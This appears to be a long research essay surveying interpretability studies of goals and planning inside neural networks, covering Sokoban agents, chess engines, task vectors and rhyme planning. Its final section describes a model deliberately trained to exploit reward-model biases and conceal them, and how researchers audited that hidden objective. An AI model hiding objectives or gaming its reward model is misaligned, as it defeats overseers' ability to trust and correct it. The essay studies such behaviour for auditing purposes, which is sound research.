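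Agents can have orderly preferences between many targets without anyone knowing what produces them. Brown and Young predicted most of their agents' choices by giving each object a single score. They then trained 96 of those agents on one object and then on another. The preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and if the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could substantially change what the agent preferred. Brown and Young predict these effects with a model that tracks a few numbers through simulated training, but they did not look for corresponding numbers inside the agents. If an agent stored a score for each object, an experimenter should be able to raise one object's rank without changing the order of the others. If the agent instead relied on separate reflexes for shapes and colours, the same edit would probably also change the rank of every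 object that looked similar.

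## Evidence from networks that play games and do arithmetic

None of the maze studies showed whether an agent worked out its route in advance. Some networks that play harder games do plan their moves, and we might expect such a network to contain a variable for the goal of its plans. Testing this requires distinguishing plans, targets and objectives, because a network can represent one of these in its activations without representing the others. A plan is a series of future moves, such as pushing a box right twice and then down. A target is the outcome those moves should bring about, such as that box standing on a particular square. An objective is the standard that makes some outcomes or plans better than others, such as getting every box onto a marked square in as few moves as possible.

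### Decoding plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four marked squares in a small walled grid. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Its network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries activations over from one move to the next.

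The researchers guessed that the network would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. For many squares, neither move ever happens. They trained probes to read these facts from one layer's 32 activations for the square. The probes predicted what the agent went on to do far better than probes given only the level itself. Including the neighbouring squares' activations barely helped, so the network stores information about what will happen at a square in that square's own activations.

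Together, the predictions for all the squares look like routes from boxes to marked squares. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, and several sometimes grow at once. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave its network 15 extra passes, the decoded routes better matched its later actions. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when probes could first decode its routes well.

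To test whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" on the short route and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, when the edit concerned its own path, and in 56% to 81% when it concerned a box's path. Vectors from untrained probes had this effect in at most 34% of levels on average.

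An edit counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level. The boxes ended up on marked squares, but by a worse route. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network represents a plan, but because it did not change the targets, it cannot show how the network represents them.

### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network has 96 channels, 59 of which hold paths. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The network builds these paths with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square.

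1. Some kernels respond to the box and the marked square in the picture. They activate path channels on nearby squares, such as the box-right channel just to the left of the marked square.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these pieces one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the marked square. Weaker kernels let a path turn a corner by passing activation to another direction's channel.
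3. Negative contributions stop the path at walls and at the marked square. If a path hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can grow.
4. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one is left.
5. Other channels pick out the direction at the agent's own square, which becomes the next move.

The researchers tested the competition on a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but then only the route that began by going down stayed active, because the kernels for "down" are slightly stronger than those for "right". When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions' channels, both routes stayed active. The network stores later pushes in separate long-term channels, which don't take part in this competition, so one box's route can go through a square that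 another box will cross first.

To test how the network erases failed paths, they made the negative values positive. In the long-term channels, this kept the neighbouring part of the path from being erased in 85% of cases. In one level, the network then tried to route a box through a wall.

### Changing what the Sokoban network aims for

In this process, backward paths start from the marked squares, and paths also stop at them. Eight channels mainly track where these squares are, so the network represents its targets as well as its plans.

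Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous move cut the solve rate by 58%. Erasing what the other 37 channels had carried over, including the eight for targets, cut it by only 11%. The network can immediately restore what it has lost about the targets because the picture shows the marked squares at every move, but it cannot read a half-built path from the picture. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that the targets matter little.

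An experimenter could test the targets directly by changing the activations that mark one of them so that they mark an empty square instead. The network should then build a path backward from that square, and a box should end up there. This is still a prediction, because the main interventions in both studies changed paths or how the network builds them. If the prediction held, the activations marking each target would represent a goal, though they could only represent where to put a box.

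Giving the network a different kind of aim would be harder. The agent treats a marked square as a destination because certain weights start a path at squares of that colour. If someone edited the input weights to swap that colour with another, the agent would push boxes onto squares of the other colour. But recolouring the picture would have the same effect, so, as with the edits to the cheese network, it would be unclear whether the edit had changed the agent's beliefs or its desires. If the new aim were to line the boxes up along a wall, there would be no obvious variable to change, because the whole process connects boxes to marked squares.

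The preference for short routes is even harder to adjust. Longer paths don't have weaker activations, even though each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The network usually chooses short paths because it builds paths gradually and the short ones connect first. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The researchers found no activation that represents the penalty for a move, so they had none to adjust to strengthen or weaken this preference.

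The paper concludes that this network is a mesa-optimizer, the kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory. It argues that the path activations resemble estimates of value, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network picks the path with the higher activation. The network clearly searches, but it is more doubtful that it represents its objective explicitly. The activations indicate how good each path is, but the criteria for a good path are in the weights that produce those activations.

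The network's aim is partly separate from its planning machinery, even though the network has no separate place to insert a new aim. The original network failed on zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide because long paths faded before they connected. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 squares wide. This improved its planning without changing its aim.

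Some of the network remains unexplained, including 21 of its channels and what determines when it switches between boxes. The researchers also found the main structures in four more networks they trained separately. But all five networks have the same design, with layers laid out like the game board, which makes a path easy to store as a line on a map. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in one network of a different type.

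### Looking ahead in chess

Chess programs traditionally search through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without explicit search. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games, and trained networks to predict these estimates. A short program then has the network rate every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating. The largest network reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people, with a rating of 2895, and solved 95% of 10,000 puzzles.

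Strong play therefore doesn't require a search program around the network, though the network might still search internally. The objective is also unusually easy to find here. The network estimates the chance of winning for each move, and the program outside it picks the move with the highest estimate. If a programmer made the program pick the lowest instead, the same network would play to lose. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* later reported grandmaster-level chess from a language model that does use search.

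Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for search inside the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines this network with an external search, but they studied the network alone. It chooses a move in one pass and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. For their tests, they selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

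In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move. The researchers made a small change to each puzzle position that spoiled the solution, then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, the square of White's second move (h4 in this puzzle) mattered most. The average effect of patching it was large enough to reduce the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. On average, the largest effect from any unrelated square was less than a third as large, measured in log odds.

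Much of this information affects the immediate move through one attention head, a component that copies information between squares. Jenner and colleagues set one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the probability of the right move from, say, 50% to below 18%. A probe identified the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

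These experiments followed a single line of play, so they could not show whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested positions with two moves that the network rated about equally good. Disturbing a square that mattered later in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests it compares them. Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh (counting both players' moves), though traces of the seventh were faint.

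The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most in lines that end in checkmate, while a different head was more active in other lines. The network may therefore use partly separate mechanisms for checkmate and lesser gains. Later layers could still combine the results into a shared variable for winning, but neither study found one. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether the network's behavior is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

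### Finding the right move and playing another

Leela's network sometimes finds the winning move but plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not. The tests from Jenner and colleagues showed that the network looked ahead much as usual in these positions. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and the network replaced the right move with a quiet one in 68%.

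Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They calculated a direction in activation space that makes the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and steered against it. Steering just before the last layer recovered 72% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had failed without steering, but failed 129 that it had solved before. The preference is probably useful in ordinary games, where sacrifices are right much less often than in puzzles. The researchers did not determine how the network implements the preference, and they tested the steering on only one network.

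The network also has a second output that estimates the result of the game. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after each move, this output rated the right move's position higher than the chosen move's in 97% of cases. So the network can rank the two positions correctly when it receives both, even though it chooses the worse move. This counts against the idea that one variable for winning governs both outputs. It doesn't quite mean that the network acts against its own objective, because it may never have computed those estimates in the original position.

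The search that produces Leela's training examples put 93% of its weight on the right move in these positions, so training did not favour the safe moves either. The complete engine's external search also found the right moves when it had enough time. That search compares positions by their estimated results, so it has an explicit objective that the network's own choice of move seems to lack.

### Predicting where a forager will go

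In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in agents that forage on a large map while avoiding predators. Each agent sees only its immediate surroundings and earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The agents have memory but no planning module. A simple decoder could estimate from an agent's activations where the agent would be 50 to 100 moves later, relative to its starting point.

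This is much weaker evidence of a plan than the Sokoban results. The decoder did better than chance only for agents that had also been trained to predict their current position. Anyone who knows where an agent is and how it usually moves can also make a fair guess about where it will be later, whether or not it has planned a route. The main experiments did not test whether changing the activations would send the agent somewhere else.

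The researchers also analyzed which known food sites the agents returned to. The agents preferred sites they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, their source of food, and they avoided sites where they had met predators. These preferences describe behaviour, but the game would also suit a test of internal targets, because a hungry agent needs cows and a thirsty one needs a lake. An experimenter could overwrite the activations for hunger in a well-fed agent. If it then set off for cows it had seen earlier, wherever they were, those activations would be helping select its target.

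### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Other networks do arithmetic without any general procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models from 2021 to 2024 solve problems such as 226 − 68 when they have to answer immediately. Most of its results are for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

They patched in activations from other problems to find the components that affect the answer. When they replaced the activations of all other components with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. In the later layers, where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough for each of the four operations.

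Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. No such rule can give the answer alone, but several together can. Suppose, for example, that other rules raise the scores of answers that end in 8 and answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves that remainder, so it gets support from every rule and scores highest.

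Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this general kind. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy did not fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. The researchers then removed neurons for the rules that should apply to a particular problem. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules. In one model, Pythia, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they checked. They found no sign that an earlier, more general method had given way to the rules.

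The 91% figure is a share of neurons, not of answers, and it depends on which rules the researchers looked for. They also searched for the important components using only problems the models had solved. These models read a number such as 226 as a single unit, so a model that reads one digit at a time might learn a method closer to the one children learn at school.

The evidence from the board game Othello is similar. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), cited by Nikankin and colleagues, found that a network trained to predict legal moves relies on many heuristics. Networks trained on Othello moves can also learn to keep track of the board, according to work cited by Jenner and colleagues. Both findings can be true, because many local rules can together produce an accurate representation of the board.

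These results are evidence against inferring a general procedure from good performance across many cases. They show less about goals. A subtraction has one answer, and the model doesn't have to find another route to it when one route is blocked. Predicting legal moves in Othello doesn't require telling good moves from bad ones, so representing winning wouldn't have helped the network in training. Leela's network may be a better guide to systems that do pursue something, and in it look-ahead and rules of thumb coexist and compete to determine the move.

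### Why an objective can stay in the weights

As with the coin and the cheese, a network needs activations to represent its target or objective only if that target or objective varies in training. The marked squares were in different places in each Sokoban level, but boxes always belonged on them. The weights could therefore encode this rule without any activation representing it. Similarly, every game in Leela's training rewarded winning, so its network didn't need activations to represent winning as the aim.

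A network can have an objective in its weights that isn't a bundle of heuristics. The Sokoban network applies the same kernels at every square, so it uses the same mechanism to treat a marked square as a destination anywhere on the board. This mechanism affects where paths start and where they stop, and an engineer who wanted to change it would have to change both, but that would be much less work than rewriting a separate rule for every situation.

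Researchers could look for an objective in the activations by training a network whose objective varies. Suppose each Sokoban level had red and blue marked squares and a flag of one colour, and only boxes on squares of the flag's colour earned reward. The network would have to use the flag's colour in its planning. Patching the activations that carry this information from a level with a blue flag into one with a red flag should then make the agent push boxes onto the blue squares, wherever they were. Researchers could also train a chess network on both ordinary chess and a version in which the aim is to lose, with an input indicating which game it is playing.

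Even then, only part of the objective would be in the activations. The flag's colour would select between two aims, but the rule that boxes belong on squares of that colour would still be in the weights. The same is true of the planner on the coin grid, whose search routine makes it walk to the stored square instead of away from it.

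## How language models represent a goal given in the prompt

The coloured flags proposed for Sokoban would vary the agent's objective during training. Language model training already does this on a huge scale, because the model learns to continue recipes, arguments and poems, and later to follow instructions on almost any subject. Its weights are the same for every prompt, so its activations must carry information about the task in the current prompt.

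This makes it harder to say what a model's goals are. A model could have a general place to store whatever goal the prompt gives it, and the machinery to pursue that goal, without having a fixed goal of its own. It could also have a fixed goal in its weights that affects how it treats every prompt.

### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on text grids. The prompt explained the symbols and asked the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and the model reasoned in writing before each move. The grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model made optimal moves 97% of the time on the smallest grids, 79% on the largest, and 67% in the densest mazes.

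The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance, and they conclude that the model responds to the task rather than to accidental features of a layout. But if the original grids had the goal on every side equally often, the test could not detect a preference for one direction. A model that tended to go right would do better on some grids after a reflection and worse on just as many, so its average would stay the same.

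Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still collected the useless key in 17% of runs. On these grids, 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key, though these were only about 2% of all its moves. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs on these grids, compared with 76% on the same grids without the key.

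Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt for these grids explains how keys open doors and stresses that the model must pick up the key first, so the model's attraction to the key may come from the prompt instead. Removing that explanation while leaving the key on the grid would help to tell which source is responsible.

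### A blurred map of the grid

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues gave a probe some of the model's activations and the coordinates of one square. The probe classified the square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or outside the grid. A non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time overall, and 75.7% on grids 11 squares wide. It correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. It was much worse at identifying walls.

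A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, reached 39.1% on the 11-square grids. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the linear probe received the coordinates as separate inputs. It could add a score for the activations to a score for the coordinates, but it could not check whether the two matched. It would have failed even if the model had stored the goal's column and row as two plain numbers. When the researchers trained probes to estimate the distance to the goal, which doesn't require such a check, the linear probe did nearly as well as the non-linear one, with an average error of 3.4 steps compared with 3.2 before the model reasoned.

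After the model had written out its reasoning, the non-linear probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60%. However, a decoder trained to predict the model's coming moves got the next move right 66% of the time after reasoning, compared with 42% before and 25% by chance. The decoder predicted longer sequences better before reasoning than after. Before reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance.

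Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activations represent from the overall layout towards the immediate choice. Another possibility is that the probed activations hold less information about the goal's position and the route because the model can look up the position and part of the route in its written reasoning.

The researchers also used the decoded maps to test whether the model's mistakes came from wrong beliefs. On average, 58% of its non-optimal moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct. This is only weak evidence that the model was heading for the goal but had misjudged where things were, because two of the four moves are often optimal on open floor, so a mistaken move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fit the real grid better than the decoded one, with 87% optimal on the real grid and 83%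 on the decoded one.

In the experiments described earlier, patching a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the information is spread across layers.

Patching every layer at once did change the moves, but it would do so in any model that reads the grid, whether or not the model has a goal variable. Replacing every layer's activations for the whole grid has much the same effect as showing the model a different grid. Replacing them at the symbol just before the move copies over a decision that the other run has already made. The experiments therefore do not identify a representation of the goal that the model uses to choose its moves.

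### A task in a single vector

Simpler tasks give better evidence that a model can represent a prompted goal compactly. A language model that reads "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" will usually continue with "Yellow". The prompt contains no instruction to name colours, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tests whether the model compresses the examples into one vector and then applies that vector to the new word.

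They first gave the model the examples followed by an irrelevant word, such as "Plum", and an arrow. They recorded the activations at the final arrow in a middle layer and called them a task vector. They then gave the model only "Corn" and an arrow, and overwrote the activations at that arrow with the task vector. This second prompt contained no examples, so if the model still performed the task, the information about it had to come from the vector.

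Across 18 tasks, including translation, plurals and capital cities, models given the vector instead of the examples kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. With neither, they were right only 10% to 20% of the time. In another test, the prompt contained examples of one task while the researchers inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

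In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced such a vector to attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier words to later ones. They gave the model examples with the answers shuffled, so that it could no longer infer the task, and then replaced one head's output with that head's average output on properly matched examples. The heads that did most to restore the right answer carried information about the task. In GPT-J, an early open model, the ten most effective heads were enough to form a task's function vector, which is the sum of their average outputs for that task.

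Adding this vector to a layer about a third of the way through GPT-J raised its accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, with no examples in the prompt. In the largest version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence about what a given word usually means, adding the vector for antonyms raised how often it gave the opposite from 0.3% to 68%. With the vector for translation into French, GPT-J gave the meaning of "daily" as "tous les jours".

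Todd and colleagues could sometimes build a vector for a new task by arithmetic. Suppose the input is a list of countries. The vector for naming the capital of the last country should be roughly

copy the last item + capital of the first item − copy the first item

because the subtraction cancels the parts about copying and about the first item. This composed vector gave the right capital 60% of the time, better than the 32% that GPT-J managed with ten examples. For translating the last word of a list into French, however, the same method gave 6%, against 45% with examples.

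An experimenter can replace a function vector, like the stored square in the coin grid's planner, and the rest of the network will act on the replacement. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as a trigger for a procedure that the model already has. The vector itself doesn't contain instructions for carrying out the task. Also, "Give the opposite" is a rule for turning an input into an output, whereas a goal is an outcome that an agent can reach by several routes. A model could follow many such rules without being able to work out how to bring about an outcome.

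### Longer and composite tasks

Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with one-word answers, and left open whether a single vector would be enough for harder ones. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, found that it often isn't. With eight examples in the prompt, an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 reversed a sequence correctly 48% of the time. With either a task vector or a function vector in place of the examples, its accuracy was 6%. On a set of mathematics problems, examples raised the accuracy of the similarly sized Qwen3 from 19% to 61%, but a task vector raised it only to 26%. Vectors did better on some tasks, such as removing duplicates from a sequence, where a function vector raised Qwen3's accuracy from zero to 57%, compared with 77% with examples.

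Xiong and colleagues explain the failures by working out exactly how examples change the output of an attention head:

*u* = *w* × *u*′ + *b*

Here *u* is the head's output when the examples are in the prompt, and *u*′ is what the output would be if the head ignored them. The weight *w* is the share of the head's attention that goes to the rest of the text, and *b* is what the head copies from the examples. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the examples, *w* is 0.7. A fixed vector can replace *b*, but it cannot scale *u*′ by *w*.

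The researchers averaged *w* and *b* over many inputs for every head, and applied them throughout the network while the model processed a prompt without examples. This raised the score on reversing sequences from 6% to 52%. They then removed the changes one place at a time to see which mattered. For putting words in capitals, nearly all the important changes were at the fixed parts of the prompt, where earlier methods had looked. For reversing a sequence, many were at the items in the sequence, and for removing duplicates, most were at the words of the answer.

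This makes sense if a model needs more than the identity of the task to do something like reversal. At every step, it must also determine which item comes next, and the examples seem to affect how it does that. Information about the task is then partly in how the model processes its input, which is closer to Carlsmith's messy picture than to an engine that reads a goal from a slot. The model may also store a compact command, such as "reverse this", that is not enough without the changes in processing.

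*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies tasks that combine two simpler ones. An invented example is finding a word's opposite and writing it in capitals. The paper reports an experiment that averaged a model's activations over prompts for the combined task and inserted the result into prompts for each simpler task. On a scale where 0 means no help and 1 means full recovery of performance, the mean score was 0.66 across 15 combined tasks and four models. For some combinations, the activations helped a lot with one part and only a little with the other. The same activations can therefore represent both parts of a prompted goal separably, but not always equally well.

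*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compares giving a model examples of a task with giving it written instructions, and finds that partly different heads carry the task in each case. The heads that matter for instructions are also fairly useful when the model learns from examples, but the reverse is less true. This is evidence against a single set of heads that loads every goal into the network. The different heads could still write the task to a shared location, which researchers could test by looking for one later component that reads the task however it was given.

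*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the task vectors that form naturally are often weak and mixed with information about the particular input. When training explicitly rewarded networks for forming a task vector that did not depend on the input, at a chosen layer, the vectors became stronger. Explicit training can therefore give a network a cleaner representation of the task than ordinary training does.

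### Planning a rhyme

Writing rhyming verse is closer to pursuing a goal, because the writer has to arrange a whole line so that it ends on a suitable word. Researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since it predicts one word at a time, it might have started the line and chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end.

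The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they activated a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "green". In a sample of 25 poems, the second line ended with the word they had inserted 70% of the time. The same changes had no effect at other positions in the text.

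These features fit the definition of a goal representation well. They stand for an outcome, the last word of the line, and changing them alters both that word and the words leading up to it. But the model used "green" even though it did not rhyme. The features therefore represent a target word, like a marked square in Sokoban, while the aim of writing a rhyme is represented elsewhere. Planned words also appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The tool used to find them may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

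In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. For example, they took the average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. Most models then rhymed the second line with "pain" about as reliably as they normally rhymed it with the first line. To check whether the rest of the second line had changed too, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. The model chose a word with the new rhyme far more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words in the second line had also changed to fit that rhyme.

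The method worked for questions as well. When Maar and colleagues steered a model from an answer that begins with a vowel to one that doesn't, it wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. In one model, Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the information about the planned rhyme. Those heads contributed little to planning an answer, for which a different head was important. The model thus seems to have separate mechanisms of similar design for rhymes and answers, rather than one mechanism for any planned word.

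### Planning ahead or looking back

In nearly all these models, the vector worked best on the last word of the first line, so it could work even if the model hadn't chosen a rhyme in advance. Adding the difference between "pain" and "sick" to a line that ends in "sick" may make the model treat the line as if it ended in "pain". The model would then rhyme with "pain", much as the mouse in the maze went to cheese that wasn't there.

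*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities in three families of open models. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the final word of a couplet's second line from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the line break at the best layer made the second line end with the other rhyme 63% of the time. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, the same patch had almost no effect, although the probes could decode the rhyme there. Those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

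In Gemma 3, the last word of the first line also controlled the rhyme in the early layers, but around layer 30 its influence dropped sharply and the line break's influence rose. Patching any single attention head at the line break did not affect the rhyme, and neither did patching the three heads that attended most to the last word. Patching five heads together produced the other rhyme 46% of the time. The heads seem to be redundant, so a lack of effect from single heads is not enough to conclude that a model has no stored target.

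The difference between the models also means that good rhymes don't require a stored plan. A model can attend to the first line whenever it needs the rhyme, and adjust each word so that a rhyming ending remains possible. Maar and colleagues would still count this as planning, because the earlier words prepare for the last one. In the terms used here, such a model has a target in its text but may have no separate variable for it in its activations.

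### A slot for the current task

For simple tasks and rhymes, language models come fairly close to having a goal slot. One vector can make a model produce "-ing" forms instead of past tenses, and one set of features can make it end a line of verse with an unrelated word. No experiment on the maze agents gave such precise control over so many different goals.

The evidence for a single general slot is weaker. Rhymes and answers depend on different attention heads, as do instructions and examples in part, and for harder tasks the necessary information is spread over the prompt, the input and the answer. These results fit many small slots, each connected to procedures the model has already learned, better than one place where an engineer could write any goal. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the best current ones, and few of the tasks required the model to keep pursuing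 a goal despite obstacles. A stronger test would give a model a long task with obstacles, such as repairing a program, and replace the representation of its goal halfway through. If the model then used everything it had learned about the program to pursue the new goal, its skills and its goal would be separate in the way that a goal slot requires.

Even finding exactly where a model stores a goal given in the prompt would not reveal what goals it learned in training. A task vector can encode the goal of translating into French, but the weights determine how the model uses that goal, as with the planner on the coin grid. They determine whether the model follows prompts, how hard it tries and what it refuses to do.

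Suppose two models follow every instruction in training, but one has learned to carry out the task in the prompt, while the other has learned to seek its developers' approval and does the task to earn it. Both need to represent the task, so they could have identical task vectors, and replacing these with the vector for another task would redirect both models in the same way. They would behave differently only when following the prompt no longer led to approval. To tell them apart internally, researchers would have to look for something that stays the same when the prompt changes, or compare models that had the same prompts but different training. Researchers have deliberately trained models to have hidden objectives partly because it helps to know in advance what training instilled.

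## Goals and dispositions trained into language models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues made one of the most closely studied of these models by training Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high ratings from its reward model, the separate network that rates a language model's answers during training. Reward models only approximate what people want, and a language model can learn to exploit their mistakes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training, which began with invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others could do damage, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training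 taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal this.

The remaining five preferences served as a test, and the model acted on preferences it had only read about. It would have had no reason to do this if it had learned only 47 separate habits. For example, the invented paper claimed that reward models like a poem to end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Training never rewarded such verses, but the model added one about 85% of the time when researchers asked for a one-line poem. As training went on, it also became more likely to act on new preferences that researchers described in the prompt. This looks like a general aim that draws on beliefs, because once the model has information that reward models like something, it supplies that thing without further training.

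### An aim and a habit in the same model

Researchers at Anthropic looked for the mechanism by tracing how features affect one another, as they had done for rhyming couplets. One feature normally responds to text about the fictional Oxford paper and little else, but in the trained model it was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they presented the same questions without the labels that mark a conversation between a person and an assistant, the feature was active for only one of them. Five related features were also far more active in conversations than in plain text, although one of them was active in only 19% of the conversations.

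In one test, suppressing these features reduced the chance that the model would begin a verse about its own poem from 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the model advised the user to report crimes to the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced those figures to 6% and zero.

The mechanism was different when a user asked for the best soup ingredient in one word and the model answered "Chocolate". The features for reward-model preferences contributed only weakly to this answer, while features for herbs and other cooking topics promoted it more strongly. Even so, suppressing the preference features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

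Training had rewarded chocolate directly and seems to have built a shortcut from cooking to chocolate, as Millidge's argument about storing the results of planning would predict. The extra verses had no such shortcut because training never rewarded them. The advice to vote complicates this explanation, because training had rewarded it too, though in political conversations, and it still disappeared completely when the researchers suppressed the features. With only three worked examples, it is hard to say how often direct training creates a habit that doesn't depend on the general aim.

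These features come close to the definition of a goal representation, because they affect many kinds of behaviour that serve one goal. But the researchers only removed that goal and did not replace it with another to check whether the model pursued the new one with the same skill. Until someone does, the features could still represent a subject that triggers certain behaviours rather than a goal.

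### Finding an aim without knowing what to look for

The researchers who traced these circuits knew which aim the model had. For a model whose aims nobody knows, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two networks that begin as copies of the model under study. One network receives an activation vector *h* and writes a short text about it. The other receives only the text and produces a vector *ĥ*. Training makes the average of

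‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

as small as possible, so the text has to carry as much information about *h* as it can.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained the networks on summaries of ordinary passages to make the text readable. The finished autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but their texts often contained invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text included a source that was not in the passage. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

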